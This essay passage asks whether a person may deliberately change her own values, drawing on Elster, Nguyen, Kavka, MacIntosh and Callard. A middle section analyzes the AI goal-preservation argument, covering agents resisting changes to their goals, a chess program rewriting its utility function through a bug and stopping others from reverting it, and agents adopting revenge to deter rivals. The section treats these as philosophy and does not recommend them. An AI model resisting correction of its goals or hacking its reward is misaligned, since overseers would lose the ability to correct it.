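Perhaps Ines should rearrange her week instead of changing her values. She might find a class at lunchtime, or her partner could speak Portuguese to her over breakfast, which wouldn't use up any evenings. One epigraph to the chapter on sour grapes in Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the prayer for serenity to accept what we can't change and courage to change what we can. But someone who accepts things easily may never find out what she could have changed.

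This objection is more serious when somebody else is responsible for the conflict. Suppose Ines has so few free evenings because her partner leaves all the housework to her. Learning to love her Tuesdays would make the arrangement more bearable, and he would benefit by hearing fewer complaints, even if he hadn't planned it. Elster observes that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he thinks the subjects adapt because they find frustration intolerable, not because their rulers have arranged it.

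Ines could even do this knowingly. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), David Zimmerman argues that people can compromise their autonomy by deliberately resigning themselves to oppression. Nobody would be hiding anything from Ines, so she would pass Colburn's test, and she would be planning her character in Elster's sense. If Zimmerman is right, she could still be compromising her autonomy.

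Ines can ask her partner to do the ironing and also learn to enjoy Portuguese. Sometimes there is nobody to complain to, because her evenings are limited and the uncles are not going to learn English in their seventies. Even when circumstances can change, they may take years to do so, and she has to live with them in the meantime. Doing both seems a good answer when the conflict comes from a shortage of time. It is less convincing when the cause is unfair treatment, because people often protest only when they are unhappy enough, and a happier Ines might stop asking about the ironing.

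### Ready-made values

Suppose instead that Ines downloads a language app that gives her points and counts how many days in a row she has practiced. Soon she can't go to bed without doing her exercises. Nguyen says people use apps like Duolingo because points and levels help them do things they would otherwise put off. They are hoping for what he calls value capture, which happens when someone whose values are subtle, or still forming, adopts a simplified version from outside, often a score, and lets it dominate her reasoning without adapting it to her own life.

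One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European vacation with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they canceled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He also describes research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Applicants used to read about a school's mission, visit it and ask themselves what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. After a magazine began publishing rankings, most applicants relied on those. Some were sensibly thinking of employers, who also care about the rankings, but most seemed to care about the rankings themselves.

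Such values make choices easier, give people clear feedback, and are easy to justify to others. Nguyen thinks a shared, precise measure can be worth more than a value tailored to each person when many people have to coordinate, as in reducing carbon emissions.

People lose the fit between their values and their lives. Companies and institutions favor measures that are easy to count across thousands of people, and the points on Ines's app weren't designed around talking with her partner's uncles. She also stops adjusting her aims to how she feels, whereas Nguyen did adjust his when he changed his approach to climbing. He doesn't object to getting values from other people. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he then worked out for himself what he liked in it. Ines could learn to love Portuguese in the same way from the man at the next desk.

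The temptation model shows how much worse off a bad fit could leave her. Suppose studying the novel has a considered value of 10 and a pull of 7, as it would if she had come to care about Portuguese. The app offers easy drills that earn many points but teach her little, with a considered value of 3 and a pull of 15. The drills total 18, the novel 17 and the evening off 13, so she does the drills. She feels no sacrifice, but her evening is worth only 3, compared with 8 without the app and 4 when she used to give in and cook.

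Ines needn't delete the app. Nguyen doesn't count it as value capture when someone uses a score as a rough guide and keeps checking it against what they really care about. Ines could ask every few months whether she understands more of the conversation at Sunday lunch. But she may stop checking without noticing. She might still say, sincerely, that she is learning Portuguese to talk to the family, while judging her progress only by her points and not answering when an uncle calls during her exercises.

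### When easing the conflict is defensible

The least controversial condition is that Ines shouldn't have to believe anything false. Her friend does have news, and the stew is good.

She should also have decided that the sacrifice was worth making before she made it easier, preferably after living with it for a few weeks. Dorsey would presumably agree, but Heathwood would not, because he thinks Faith has as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut.

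Colburn's requirement is that a person could know why she came to have a value and still have it. This can be hard to apply, because he allows that someone might openly decide to let an expert change her preferences by covert means. If Zimmerman is right about resignation, meeting the requirement isn't enough.

Raising her regard for what she chooses is usually safer than lowering her regard for what she gives up. But few people would object if a smoker trained himself to find cigarettes disgusting to help himself quit.

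Nguyen's worry gives her reason to keep checking whether the value suits her, even if she acquired it knowingly and likes it. It is less clear how often she should check, because she might get less from her love of Portuguese if she were always reviewing it.

Whether Ines should try to change her circumstances first is more disputed. If Heathwood is right, she has no general self-interested reason to prefer that to changing what she wants. But his argument is only about what would be good for Ines, so he could still think that her partner ought, in fairness, to do some of the ironing.

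## The argument that a rational agent keeps its values

Even if Ines meets all these conditions, there is a well-known argument that a rational agent wouldn't normally change what it values for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out for AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the same in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). They were interested in machines because a program that can rewrite its own code may also be able to rewrite its goals. But nothing in the argument depends on being a machine, so if it is sound, it should apply to Ines too. It goes like this:

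1. An agent ranks its options by the final values it has now.
2. If its final values change, it will later do less to promote the ones it has now.
3. So, unless something outweighs this, it ranks keeping its values above changing them.

The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it could add the goal of making staples. It would then use some of its steel for staples and make fewer paperclips. The machine would reject the change, because it decides by its present values, which give staples no value. In another common example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill some if he took it.

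Bostrom points out that the argument applies only to final goals. The machine would readily drop the goal of buying steel from one supplier if it found a cheaper one.

The argument can look like a piece of mathematics. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of a plan a by the agent's present values. If it keeps those values, it will carry out the plan they rank highest. If it changes them, it will carry out some plan b that its new values rank highest. Whatever b is,

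$$\max_a EU(a) \ge EU(b),$$

so by its present values the agent can't gain by changing, though it may lose nothing if both sets of values lead to the same plan. This assumes that the agent always carries out the plan it ranks highest. It also assumes that its values affect the world only through what it does.

### Judging the future by present values

The first premise isn't true of every possible agent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it does. The program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. If it judges each possible future by the utility function it would have in that future, it should use the bug, because it would then always have a perfect score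 and would only need to stop anyone from changing it back. If it judges by its present utility function, it should not use the bug, because it would no longer try to win.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent judges the future by its current utility function and anticipates how a change would affect its later behavior. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that some common learning systems don't meet these conditions. Some learn which actions tend to be rewarded without modeling the future, and others don't account for how modifying themselves would affect their later behavior.

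Ines does accept the first premise. She is asking whether coming to love Portuguese would serve what she cares about now, mainly the family and her evenings, rather than how contented she would be once she loved it.

### Serving old values by adding a new one

The second premise fails for Ines. By her present judgement of what the evenings are worth, coming to care about Portuguese would raise a Thursday from 4 to 8, because she would stop giving in and taking the evening off. The paperclip machine doesn't have this problem, since it makes paperclips whenever it judges that best and doesn't suffer from not making staples. If Soares is right about his aspiring rock star, the second premise fails for her too.

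Someone who doesn't reliably do what she judges best may also be bad at choosing how to change. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyzes agents that choose imperfectly or have inaccurate knowledge. Those that choose imperfectly can drift away from their original goals exponentially fast as they keep modifying themselves. Inaccurate knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. If each change preserved 95 percent of what an agent originally cared about, for example, only about 8 percent would be left after fifty changes.

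Ines's weakness gives her a reason to change her values, but also a reason to be careful about how she does it. On a Thursday evening, when she is tempted to take the night off, she might decide that it would be simpler to stop caring about her partner's family. She would do better to decide when she isn't tempted, and to live with each change for a while before making another.

### When other people reward the change

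An agent's values can also affect the world through how others react to them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about his paper, Omohundro describes a case he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows it to a possible attacker.

Suppose the paperclip machine will make 100 paperclips if a rival leaves it alone and 20 if the rival robs it, and that retaliating would cost it another 10. With its original values, it wouldn't retaliate after a robbery, because it would rather have 20 paperclips than 10. The rival can work this out, so it robs the machine. If the machine really wanted revenge, and the rival could see that it did, the rival might stay away. The change is worth making if the chance of deterring the rival is p and

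$$100p + 10(1-p) > 20,$$

which is true whenever p is more than one in nine. The machine can't get the same benefit by keeping its old values and planning to act vengefully, because the rival can see that it would have no reason to go through with the plan.

Friendlier bargains can also give an agent reason to change its goals. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. Other agents may also simply care what its goals are. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a system that had become very poor might accept payment to start promoting a company's products, and one defeated in war might accept new goals that kept some of its old ones to avoid being destroyed.

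Both writers also mention exceptions that don't involve anyone else. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save memory if that part is unlikely to matter. Or it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

These cases refute the claim that a rational agent never changes its final values, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that it changes them only when its present values favor doing so. The revenge-seeking machine and Ines both decide this way. Omohundro and Bostrom make the weaker claim, since they expect agents to preserve their goals in most cases, not all.

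The weaker claim is more plausible but predicts less. To know whether an agent will keep its values, we have to know how often it would gain from changing them. A paperclip machine with no rivals and perfect self-control might almost never gain from a change, but someone who is easily tempted and lives among people who care what she values might gain quite often.

### Was it ever her real utility function?

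Some defenders of the argument go further and claim that anything an agent wants to change was never its real utility function, because a utility function is supposed to represent everything the agent wants. If Ines wants to care about Portuguese, they would say, her real utility function must already favor caring about it, so she isn't changing that function.

An apparent change in values is sometimes only a change in how an agent pursues the values it already had. Omohundro describes a chess machine that records its wins in a register. If its designers tell it to make the number in the register as large as possible, it may stop playing and increase the number directly. Its goal would be the same even if it seemed to have lost interest in chess, because winning games was only ever a means to a bigger number.

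As a general claim, though, this makes the argument true by definition. No agent could count as deliberately changing its real utility function, so we would learn nothing about whether Ines will keep what we ordinarily call her values. The sceptic about value change similarly supposed that Garry had a taste for poetry before he could read.

The claim also leads to a regress. We might explain Ines's wish by giving her a higher-order utility function that ranks the ordinary ones she could have, and that puts one with a love of Portuguese above her present one. But she might want to change the higher-order function too, perhaps because she thinks she is too eager to improve herself. We would then need a third function to rank the possible second ones, and so on. She has no real utility function if the series never stops, and if it does stop, we need a reason to call the last function the real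 one.

The temptation model explains her wish without starting the regress. She wants to change the momentary pull v because of her considered value u, so we don't need another function to rank u. She does want to change her "real utility function" if that means whatever explains her actions, but mostly doesn't if it means her settled judgement. Coming to think Portuguese worth her evenings even after a separation would change that judgement too. By her present values, that change would be a loss, as the argument implies, but she might accept it in return for easier Tuesdays.

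*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Totschnig, traces the idea that goals are final to the assumption that an agent has a utility function and always tries to maximize it. Such an agent would never knowingly alter that function. Frankfurt's unwilling addict doesn't fit this assumption, because he wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire.

### Desires that aren't about the distant future

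In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that goal preservation follows from preferences about how the world will be after a course of action is over, but not from preferences that can also depend on what happens along the way. He borrows the example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and then another cent to swap it back. The customer is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to and from the kitchen.

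The argument works well for desires about distant outcomes. If Ines wants to be close to her family in ten years, she has a reason to want to still care about them next year, because otherwise she might stop visiting. If she wants to cook tonight, that gives her no similar reason to want to like cooking next year, since losing her taste for it then wouldn't affect tonight's meal.

Many values are hard to place on either side of this distinction. Someone who values honesty might want to tell the truth today, or she might want her whole life to contain as few lies as possible. The argument gives her a reason to protect her honesty only if she wants the second. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related difficulty, that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what promoting a goal means. Such an account is easy to give for paperclips, which can be counted,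 but harder for honesty.

Desires that aren't just about how things end up can still be stable. Byrnes sketches an AI system that ranks plans partly by how many paperclips they would produce and partly by how well they fit the idea of humans staying in control. A plan to remove the system's concern for human control would fit that idea badly, so the system would reject it.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) tries to explain why people are so relaxed about their values changing. He thinks that for a utility maximizer, the main effect of wanting something is getting it, so it wants to keep its current desires. People's desires about their own desires, he argues, come mostly from what he calls Approval Reward, a brain signal that makes it pleasant to receive or imagine other people's approval. People therefore tend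 to want the desires that would impress their friends and the people they admire. If those people would admire someone whose values develop over time, nothing makes them hold on to their present values. His example is disliking homework but wanting to like it, which he considers perfectly normal in people but odd in a utility maximizer.

The mechanism is speculative, and Byrnes says that the hypothalamus cells he thinks produce it are hypothesized. But if he is right, it will be harder to find out why Ines wants to love Portuguese. A wish for approval from her partner's mother might not fade even if nobody could ever learn how Ines felt, because she could still imagine the approval when she was alone. Seeing whether the wish faded when she came to admire different people would be more revealing.

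However, Ines could wish she wanted to study for the practical reason that wanting to would make her Tuesdays easier, rather than out of approval. A utility maximizer that felt the same discomfort would have the same reason.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

The objections so far accept that an agent makes a mistake if it gives up a goal for nothing. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, including keeping their goals.) They agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but argue that instrumental rationality, which concerns taking the means to one's goals, doesn't forbid dropping a goal.

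Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day she does something else. Southan and colleagues argue that she was never instrumentally irrational, because she took the means to her goal while she had it and had no reason to paint once she had lost it.

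This fits one common view of rationality, the "wide-scope" view, on which it is irrational to have a goal, believe that some means is necessary to it, and not intend to take that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that an agent can resolve this conflict by intending the means, dropping the goal or giving up the belief. It also reports the objection that these three responses don't all seem equally rational. A student who needs to revise to pass an exam can become consistent by deciding that revision isn't necessary, but this hardly seems as sensible as revising.

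An obvious objection is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she goes on wanting it. Southan and colleagues reply that keeping a goal differs from other means. If Marian threw away her only tin of paint, she would still have the goal on the second day and would fail to achieve it, but if she loses the goal, she doesn't fail at anything she is then trying to do. One critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal, rather than in failing to achieve it, and that Marian doesn't take those means while she still has the goal.

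The critic seems to be right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, because the wall stays unpainted whatever she wants on the second day. Southan and colleagues' reply would work better if her goal were never to fail at anything she was trying to do, since dropping a goal is one way to avoid failing at it. Gandhi's goal isn't of that kind. He wants people to live, and anyone he killed would still be dead even if he no longer minded killing. Southan answers that Gandhi may have a moral reason to refuse the pill, but that defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on moral reasons, because they want their conclusion to hold for any rational agent. But Gandhi doesn't need morality to see that taking the pill would prevent what he wants. A pure egoist could use the same reasoning to refuse a pill that would make him generous.

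Other critics, in the online discussion of the paper, tried to describe an agent that wouldn't mind losing its goals. One, Petr, imagined a machine that considers only the next step. It can make 10 paperclips and keep its goal, or make 10 paperclips and start wanting cakes instead. It has no reason to prefer either option, whereas a machine that counted all the paperclips it would ever make would keep its goal. Another critic considered an agent that judges each future moment by the values it will have at that moment. That agent would want to switch at once to goals that were very easy to achieve, so it wouldn't be indifferent to changing its goals.

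Southan replies that the disagreement is about what it is to have a goal, not about shortsighted agents or maximizing satisfaction. He defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Seth Herd, another participant, objects that someone who doesn't care whether a thing happens doesn't really have it as a goal. For example, an employee might tell his boss that his goal is to finish a report when he has no desire to finish it. If an agent can have a goal without caring about it, as Southan allows, it might drop the goal without making a mistake. But Ines cares about her values. She wants to be close to the family, and if she had to press a button to keep that wish, she would press it.

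### Ideal agents and ordinary people

The argument is strong for an agent that meets its conditions. Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that can make any change to itself at any time. They prove that if it foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its present utility function, acting optimally always leaves its goals essentially unchanged, so its designers don't have to penalize self-modification. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* considers agents whose desires are chosen at random and finds that rationality still biases them toward keeping those desires. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the agent having a goal as simple as making paperclips, though other considerations can outweigh a bias.

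People are often happy to let their values drift. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what their values are and want to be able to correct their beliefs about them. But he thinks they sometimes willingly change the values themselves. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if she doesn't particularly like children now. She may already want to become a person who loves someone in that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent, which she couldn't have without the love. Either way, she has a reason to change her values, based on what she already values.

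A person can accept the argument's reasoning and still change some of her values. She should ask how she would act and feel with the new value, and whether, judged by her present values, that would be better than going without it. Gandhi should refuse his pill. Ines should try to love Portuguese if the numbers for her Tuesdays and Thursdays are roughly right, but she has never loved a language before and may be wrong about how it would affect her evenings. She also can't change what she values by editing a line of code, as the paperclip machine could.

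## Whether a person can take on a value by deciding to

Ines probably can't start valuing Portuguese for its own sake just by telling herself that she now does. She can decide to read ten pages and then read them, but deciding to care about the language doesn't seem to make her care about it.

If Ines is right about her Tuesdays and Thursdays, she has a good reason to care about Portuguese. But that reason concerns what would happen if she valued Portuguese, not anything about Portuguese that is worth valuing. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, because it shows that an attitude would be useful to have, not that its object merits it. Suppose somebody offers Ines a thousand euros to believe that it is raining. She has a reason to want the belief, but the money isn't evidence of rain, and she won't be able to form the belief if she looks out at a dry street.

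### A prize for an intention

It can be just as hard to form an intention in return for a reward, Gregory Kavka argues in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire offers a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The man will win a million dollars if a brain scanner shows that, at midnight, he intends to drink the toxin the next afternoon. The money will be in his account by ten in the morning, and after that he is free to change his mind.

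At first he thinks this is an easy way to get rich. Then he runs into trouble:

1. He can't intend to drink the toxin while planning to take the money and pour the toxin away. At most, he would be intending to intend.
2. So he must really plan to drink it, which seems worth doing for a million dollars.
3. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in his account or not, and drinking won't change that.
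4. When the time comes, he will therefore have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
5. He knows all this tonight, so he can form the intention only if he can intend to do something he sees no reason to do.

He could give himself a reason to drink by signing an agreement to donate everything he owns to his least favorite political party if he doesn't, or by hiring a hitman to kill him in that case. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to himself would help only if he never released himself from such promises. As midnight approaches, he grits his teeth and says that he will drink it.

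If intentions were commands people gave themselves, he could give the command at midnight and collect. Kavka thinks they are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and that these reasons lie in the act itself or in its consequences. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. (A mathematical model doesn't remove the difficulty. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built one and found that the action it recommends is irrational.)

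Ines can easily intend to go to class, because she has good reasons to go. But she can't value Portuguese for its own sake on demand, just as the man with the vial can't intend to drink the toxin on demand. Unlike the toxin, though, Portuguese may have a good deal to recommend it. Suppose the toxin also cured the man's severe hay fever. He might then intend to drink it for that reason, and win the million as well. The prize might explain why he thought of his hay fever so quickly, but it wouldn't be his reason for drinking.

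### Changing the preference itself

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992) that the man can win without hay fever by coming to want to drink the toxin. Wanting to drink would get him the million, so by his present preferences he should acquire that want. Once he has it, he can sincerely intend to drink. Tomorrow afternoon he will drink because by then he prefers to, so he never acts against the preferences he has at the time.

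People usually accept three sorts of reason for preferring something, which are that it is objectively good, that it has a feature they already like, or that it leads to something they want. MacIntosh adds a fourth, that having the preference would help bring about something they want. Like Schmidtz, he doesn't think that adopting a preference for this reason makes the preference instrumental.

The change should be as small as possible. The man should keep disliking all nausea except the kind he has to intend in order to win a million dollars, since liking nausea in general would spoil the rest of his life.

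In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, MacIntosh (1993) mentions someone who despises the blues but can win certain people's respect only by really loving them, because those people can tell if he is pretending. In another example, a man wants as many marbles as he can get. Their owner, who is tired of guarding them, will give him five if he comes to want exactly five, and none otherwise. By his present standard five marbles are better than none, so he should give up wanting as many as possible. MacIntosh thinks he should even come to hate marbles if that were the only way to get five, which raises the question of how much his future wishes should count.

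MacIntosh also claims that, in an ideally rational person, such changes would happen directly. When someone sees good evidence for a belief, she doesn't have to do anything further to believe it. In the same way, he thinks, an ideally rational person would acquire a preference just by seeing that having it would serve the preferences she already has.

The obvious reply is that a good argument for wanting to drink should only make the man want to want to drink. Ines is in this position. MacIntosh answers that in these special situations, showing that a preference is worth having also shows that its object is worth preferring. But this comes close to assuming what he needs to prove. The billionaire pays for the intention and not for the drinking, so the attitude seems worth having even though its object isn't.

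His fallback is that someone who can't change directly can arrange to be changed, for instance by conditioning, and weigh the trouble against the benefits. Kavka agreed that such arrangements can be rational. But he thought that a person who makes them is treating himself as a mechanism to be rewired, and isn't responding to reasons during the process.

### Bad faith and caring about nothing in particular

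MacIntosh's main example resembles the paperclip machine that took on a desire for revenge. The leader of a nuclear power wants as little harm as possible, but he can deter an enemy only if he would really retaliate, and retaliating after an attack would only kill more people. MacIntosh concludes that the leader should come to prefer retaliation, at least against attackers whom the threat could have deterred. One of the many objections MacIntosh lists to his view is that this change would be in bad faith, since it may seem that someone who hates harm could make it only by acting against his own values or by fooling himself that retaliation isn't harmful.

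MacIntosh replies that the leader does neither. The leader acts on his old values when he makes the change, and on his new ones if he later retaliates. He believes throughout that retaliation kills people, and only his attitude to killing them changes. If he had changed a belief because doing so was useful, he would have been irrational, since beliefs should follow the evidence. MacIntosh sees no similar standard that a useful change in basic preferences would violate. In a later paper, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, he goes further and argues that calling such changes irrational bad faith leads to contradictions.

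This is a good answer to the charge of self-deception. Ines, too, could come to love Portuguese without telling herself anything false about her free evenings. But anyone who thinks usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for valuing something also thinks the standard for valuing it is whether it merits being valued. MacIntosh would have to show that this standard doesn't exist or doesn't matter.

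Kavka, who reviewed the paper before publication, raised a related worry, that people's values would no longer depend on the things they value. If the only justification for a preference is that having it served an earlier one, and the same is true of the earlier one, then nothing about the things preferred ever justifies preferring them. It is then unclear why satisfying these preferences should matter to anyone.

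MacIntosh answers that having a basic preference for something is the same as having it matter to you. Someone born liking chocolate cares about getting it without first needing a justification. He adds that believing in objective value wouldn't help, because a person can believe that something is good and be unmoved by it. Basic preferences can still respond to features of things. A man with a basic preference for anything sweet will want a particular cake when he learns that it is sweet.

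So MacIntosh can explain why Ines would care about Portuguese once she valued it. It is less clear how usefulness alone could lead her to value it. Suppose a friend tells her that her Tuesdays would be easier if she loved whatever is named in a sealed envelope. She would have as strong a reason of MacIntosh's kind as she now has to value Portuguese, but she couldn't begin to love the thing without opening the envelope. Perhaps an ideally rational agent could, though it is hard to say what that agent would be loving.

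### Which new values MacIntosh allows

MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, argues that the values a rational person already has limit which new ones she may acquire. She must keep her current values if keeping them would serve them best, and revise them if revising them would serve them better. If both would serve them equally well, she may do either. Nobody chooses their first values for a reason, but those values constrain all the ones they acquire later.

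MacIntosh illustrates some of the permitted changes with a man who likes collecting peaches. The man may come to want to visit the peach market because he can get peaches there. He may also come to prefer a kind of fruit after learning that peaches are one. If peaches become extinct, he can do nothing more for his old value, so he is free to replace it and become a philosopher. The surprising changes are those like the toxin drinker's, in which having the new value helps to bring about what the person valued before. Growing older may also give someone new values, such as wanting children. MacIntosh thinks she can't be irrational for acquiring a value she couldn't avoid, but she has no duty to serve it in advance, only to take it into account in her plans as she would the weather.

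Much like Omohundro and Bostrom, MacIntosh expects a rational agent to keep its values unless changing them would improve how others treat it. Ines might fit this exception if her partner's mother could tell whether someone truly loved the language and would open up only to someone who did.

But Ines mostly wants to change because of how she herself behaves and feels, and MacIntosh is much less sympathetic to that reason. He discusses Schmidtz's case of a man who wants to stay alive but gets so bored and careless that a predator is likely to eat him. Having children to raise would give him a reason to pay attention. MacIntosh agrees that this may be a sensible remedy, but thinks the remedy compensates for a failure of rationality. If the man wants above all to live, he already has all the motive he should need.

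On Thursdays, Ines fits this description. She thinks studying is better and doesn't do it, so a fully rational Ines would need no help from a love of Portuguese. On Tuesdays she does go to class and merely finds it unpleasant. MacIntosh allows that a person may reasonably be bored when she dislikes the means to her goal, though not enough to give the goal up. He also admits to assuming that boredom can be rational or irrational, unlike exhaustion, which just happens to people. Wanting to stay on the sofa after a day's work seems a lot like exhaustion. Even where MacIntosh is right, his point doesn't count against Ines's plan, because it only means that the plan is for someone who isn't ideally rational, and he says that Schmidtz describes such people well.

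### Practice, company and attention

Even if Ines can't come to love Portuguese just by seeing that it would be useful, she can do things that might lead her to love it. People often do this. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, describes how they take classes, watch others, find mentors to imitate and fellow learners to compete with, and repeat an exercise until they get it right without knowing beforehand what "right" is. They do work they don't always enjoy, and sometimes pretend to enjoy it. They also try to resist television, naps and other pleasures that are easier to understand.

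Ines might practice by reading the same short story three times, so that by the third she isn't stopping at every verb. For company, she might sit with the man at the next desk, who can tell her why a line is funny. She could also try to notice how the grandmother tells a story, not only whether she has understood it.

This seems to avoid the problem of the wrong kind of reason. The usefulness of loving Portuguese is a good reason for an action such as opening the novel, because people act for the sake of results. Any love of the language then has to come from reading the novel. If Ines comes to love a sentence because of its rhythm, the rhythm is her reason for loving it, and her easier Tuesdays are only her reason for reading it. Similarly, offering her a thousand euros to believe that it is raining can get her to go to the window, even though it can't make her believe it.

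One could object that this only hides the problem, because Ines hopes to find the language lovable. If she dwells on every lovely phrase and hurries past the dull ones, she may end up loving the language because she needed to and using the phrases as an excuse. She may also like it slightly more just because she chose it, as happened in the experiments on choosing.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the method. MacIntosh mentions pills, hypnotherapy and rewards as ways to arrange a change of preference, and describes the theory that people can come to like a dinner bell for itself by associating it with food. If Ines ate good cheese whenever she studied Portuguese, she might grow fond of it, but the same method might equally make her fond of a telephone directory. Reading with the man at the next desk is different, because reading a directory with him probably wouldn't make her love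 it. So one way to check an indirect method is to ask whether it could fail when the thing isn't worth valuing. Most real methods are probably somewhere in between, since the man's good company could also act as a reward, as the cheese does.

It doesn't matter that she looked at Portuguese because it was useful, even though Italian may be just as beautiful. People often come to love a neighbor because they happened to live next door, but his kindness is still a reason to love him.

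But the indirect route limits what Ines can decide. She can decide to read, listen and ask questions. Whether she then finds anything to love depends partly on the language and partly on her.

### Can anyone create a new value?

Callard asks how a new value could ever be a person's own work. She adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who used it to argue against moral responsibility. If a new value follows from values the person already has, they are only working out what they were already committed to, so they create nothing new. If it doesn't, it must have come to them by accident or from outside, and the change isn't their doing.

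Suppose a woman values some end and discovers that something she hates is the means to it. Overcoming her hatred would be a real change. But the discovery can't explain that change by itself, since she could have given up the end instead. If she kept the end because she cared about it more than she hated the means, her old values determined her choice. If nothing determined it, she chose on a whim and was lucky if the result was good.

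A person also cannot create a value by approving of it, because she has to judge it by the values she already has. A feminist may conclude that, given her other commitments, she ought to care about a form of activism that does not move her. She has then changed her mind about what she ought to value, but she still does not care about the activism. This explains what goes wrong when Ines makes her announcement on the way to class.

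MacIntosh could object to the first half of the dilemma. The leader's wish to retaliate follows from his wish to prevent harm, in the sense that the old wish gave him a reason to acquire the new one. But retaliating conflicts with the old wish, so it is odd to say that he had the new one all along in some hidden form. Callard can reply that the old wish still explains the new one, and ask where the old wish came from. Repeating that question eventually leads back to an infant, who couldn't have created anything. But Ines doesn't need to have created her whole character. She would be satisfied if her affection for the family led her, through her own efforts, to love something else as well.

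Callard escapes the dilemma by denying that the earlier self must set the standard for the later one, which both halves assume. A person can have an inkling of a value and work to grasp it better, which Callard calls aspiration. The aspirant tries to live up to the person she hopes to become, and that later person's understanding determines whether her efforts were on the right track. The new value doesn't follow from her old ones, but it isn't an accident either, because she was working toward it. Her present ideas and desires still cause what she does, and the later self only supplies the standard for judging them, so the future doesn't have to cause the past.

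She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons. These have a proximate face, which appeals to the person as she is now, and a distal face, which only the person she is becoming can fully see. Suppose the man at the next desk first signed up after hearing a record of Portuguese songs. He liked the singer's voice and sensed that there was more in the songs than he could follow. The voice was enough to get him to class, but he needed years of reading before he could explain what he hoped to find there.

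On this view, changing one's values is a kind of learning. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, contrasts this with accounts on which a person decides to be changed and the change then happens by itself. The review also explains why aspirants need other people in an unusual way. A patient who wants to be cured can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor, but someone learning to appreciate music can't leave the appreciation to her teacher, because it is what she is trying to acquire.

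It is unclear which later self has this authority. If Ines becomes obsessed with the points on her language app, she may say that she has finally learned what matters. Callard can disagree, because a person can learn badly and end up seeing less of what is valuable. But then the change succeeds because of the real worth of the thing, and the later self matters because she can see that worth. MacIntosh doubts that things have any worth apart from what people prefer. If he is right, it is unclear what an aspirant could be learning. If Callard is right, the usefulness of loving Portuguese is no more evidence of its worth than the thousand euros were evidence about the rain.

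### Why Ines isn't an aspirant

When someone joins a gym because she cares about her health and expects to grow fond of exercise, Callard calls this self-cultivation. In *Aspiration*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, her podcast with the economist Robin Hanson, she says that wanting to value something doesn't count as aspiration if the only reason is to make it easier to value something else, whose value the person already fully understands. That describes Ines almost exactly. She understands why she wants to be close to her partner's family, and she wants to love Portuguese because it would make the evenings easier.

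Callard thinks self-cultivation is an ordinary and intelligible way to change, so calling Ines a self-cultivator isn't a criticism. But Ines fits the category a little awkwardly. Callard says that a person who wants to enjoy exercise for the sake of health is only trying to serve her old final value better, not to acquire a new one. Ines wants more than to enjoy her class. She wants a new final value, as aspirants do, but for a self-cultivator's reason.

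If a safe pill could make Ines love Portuguese overnight, she should, as a self-cultivator, be delighted with it. The man with the record would have been wiser to hesitate over a similar pill, because he wanted to understand what was in the songs, and the pill might have made him adore them without understanding them.

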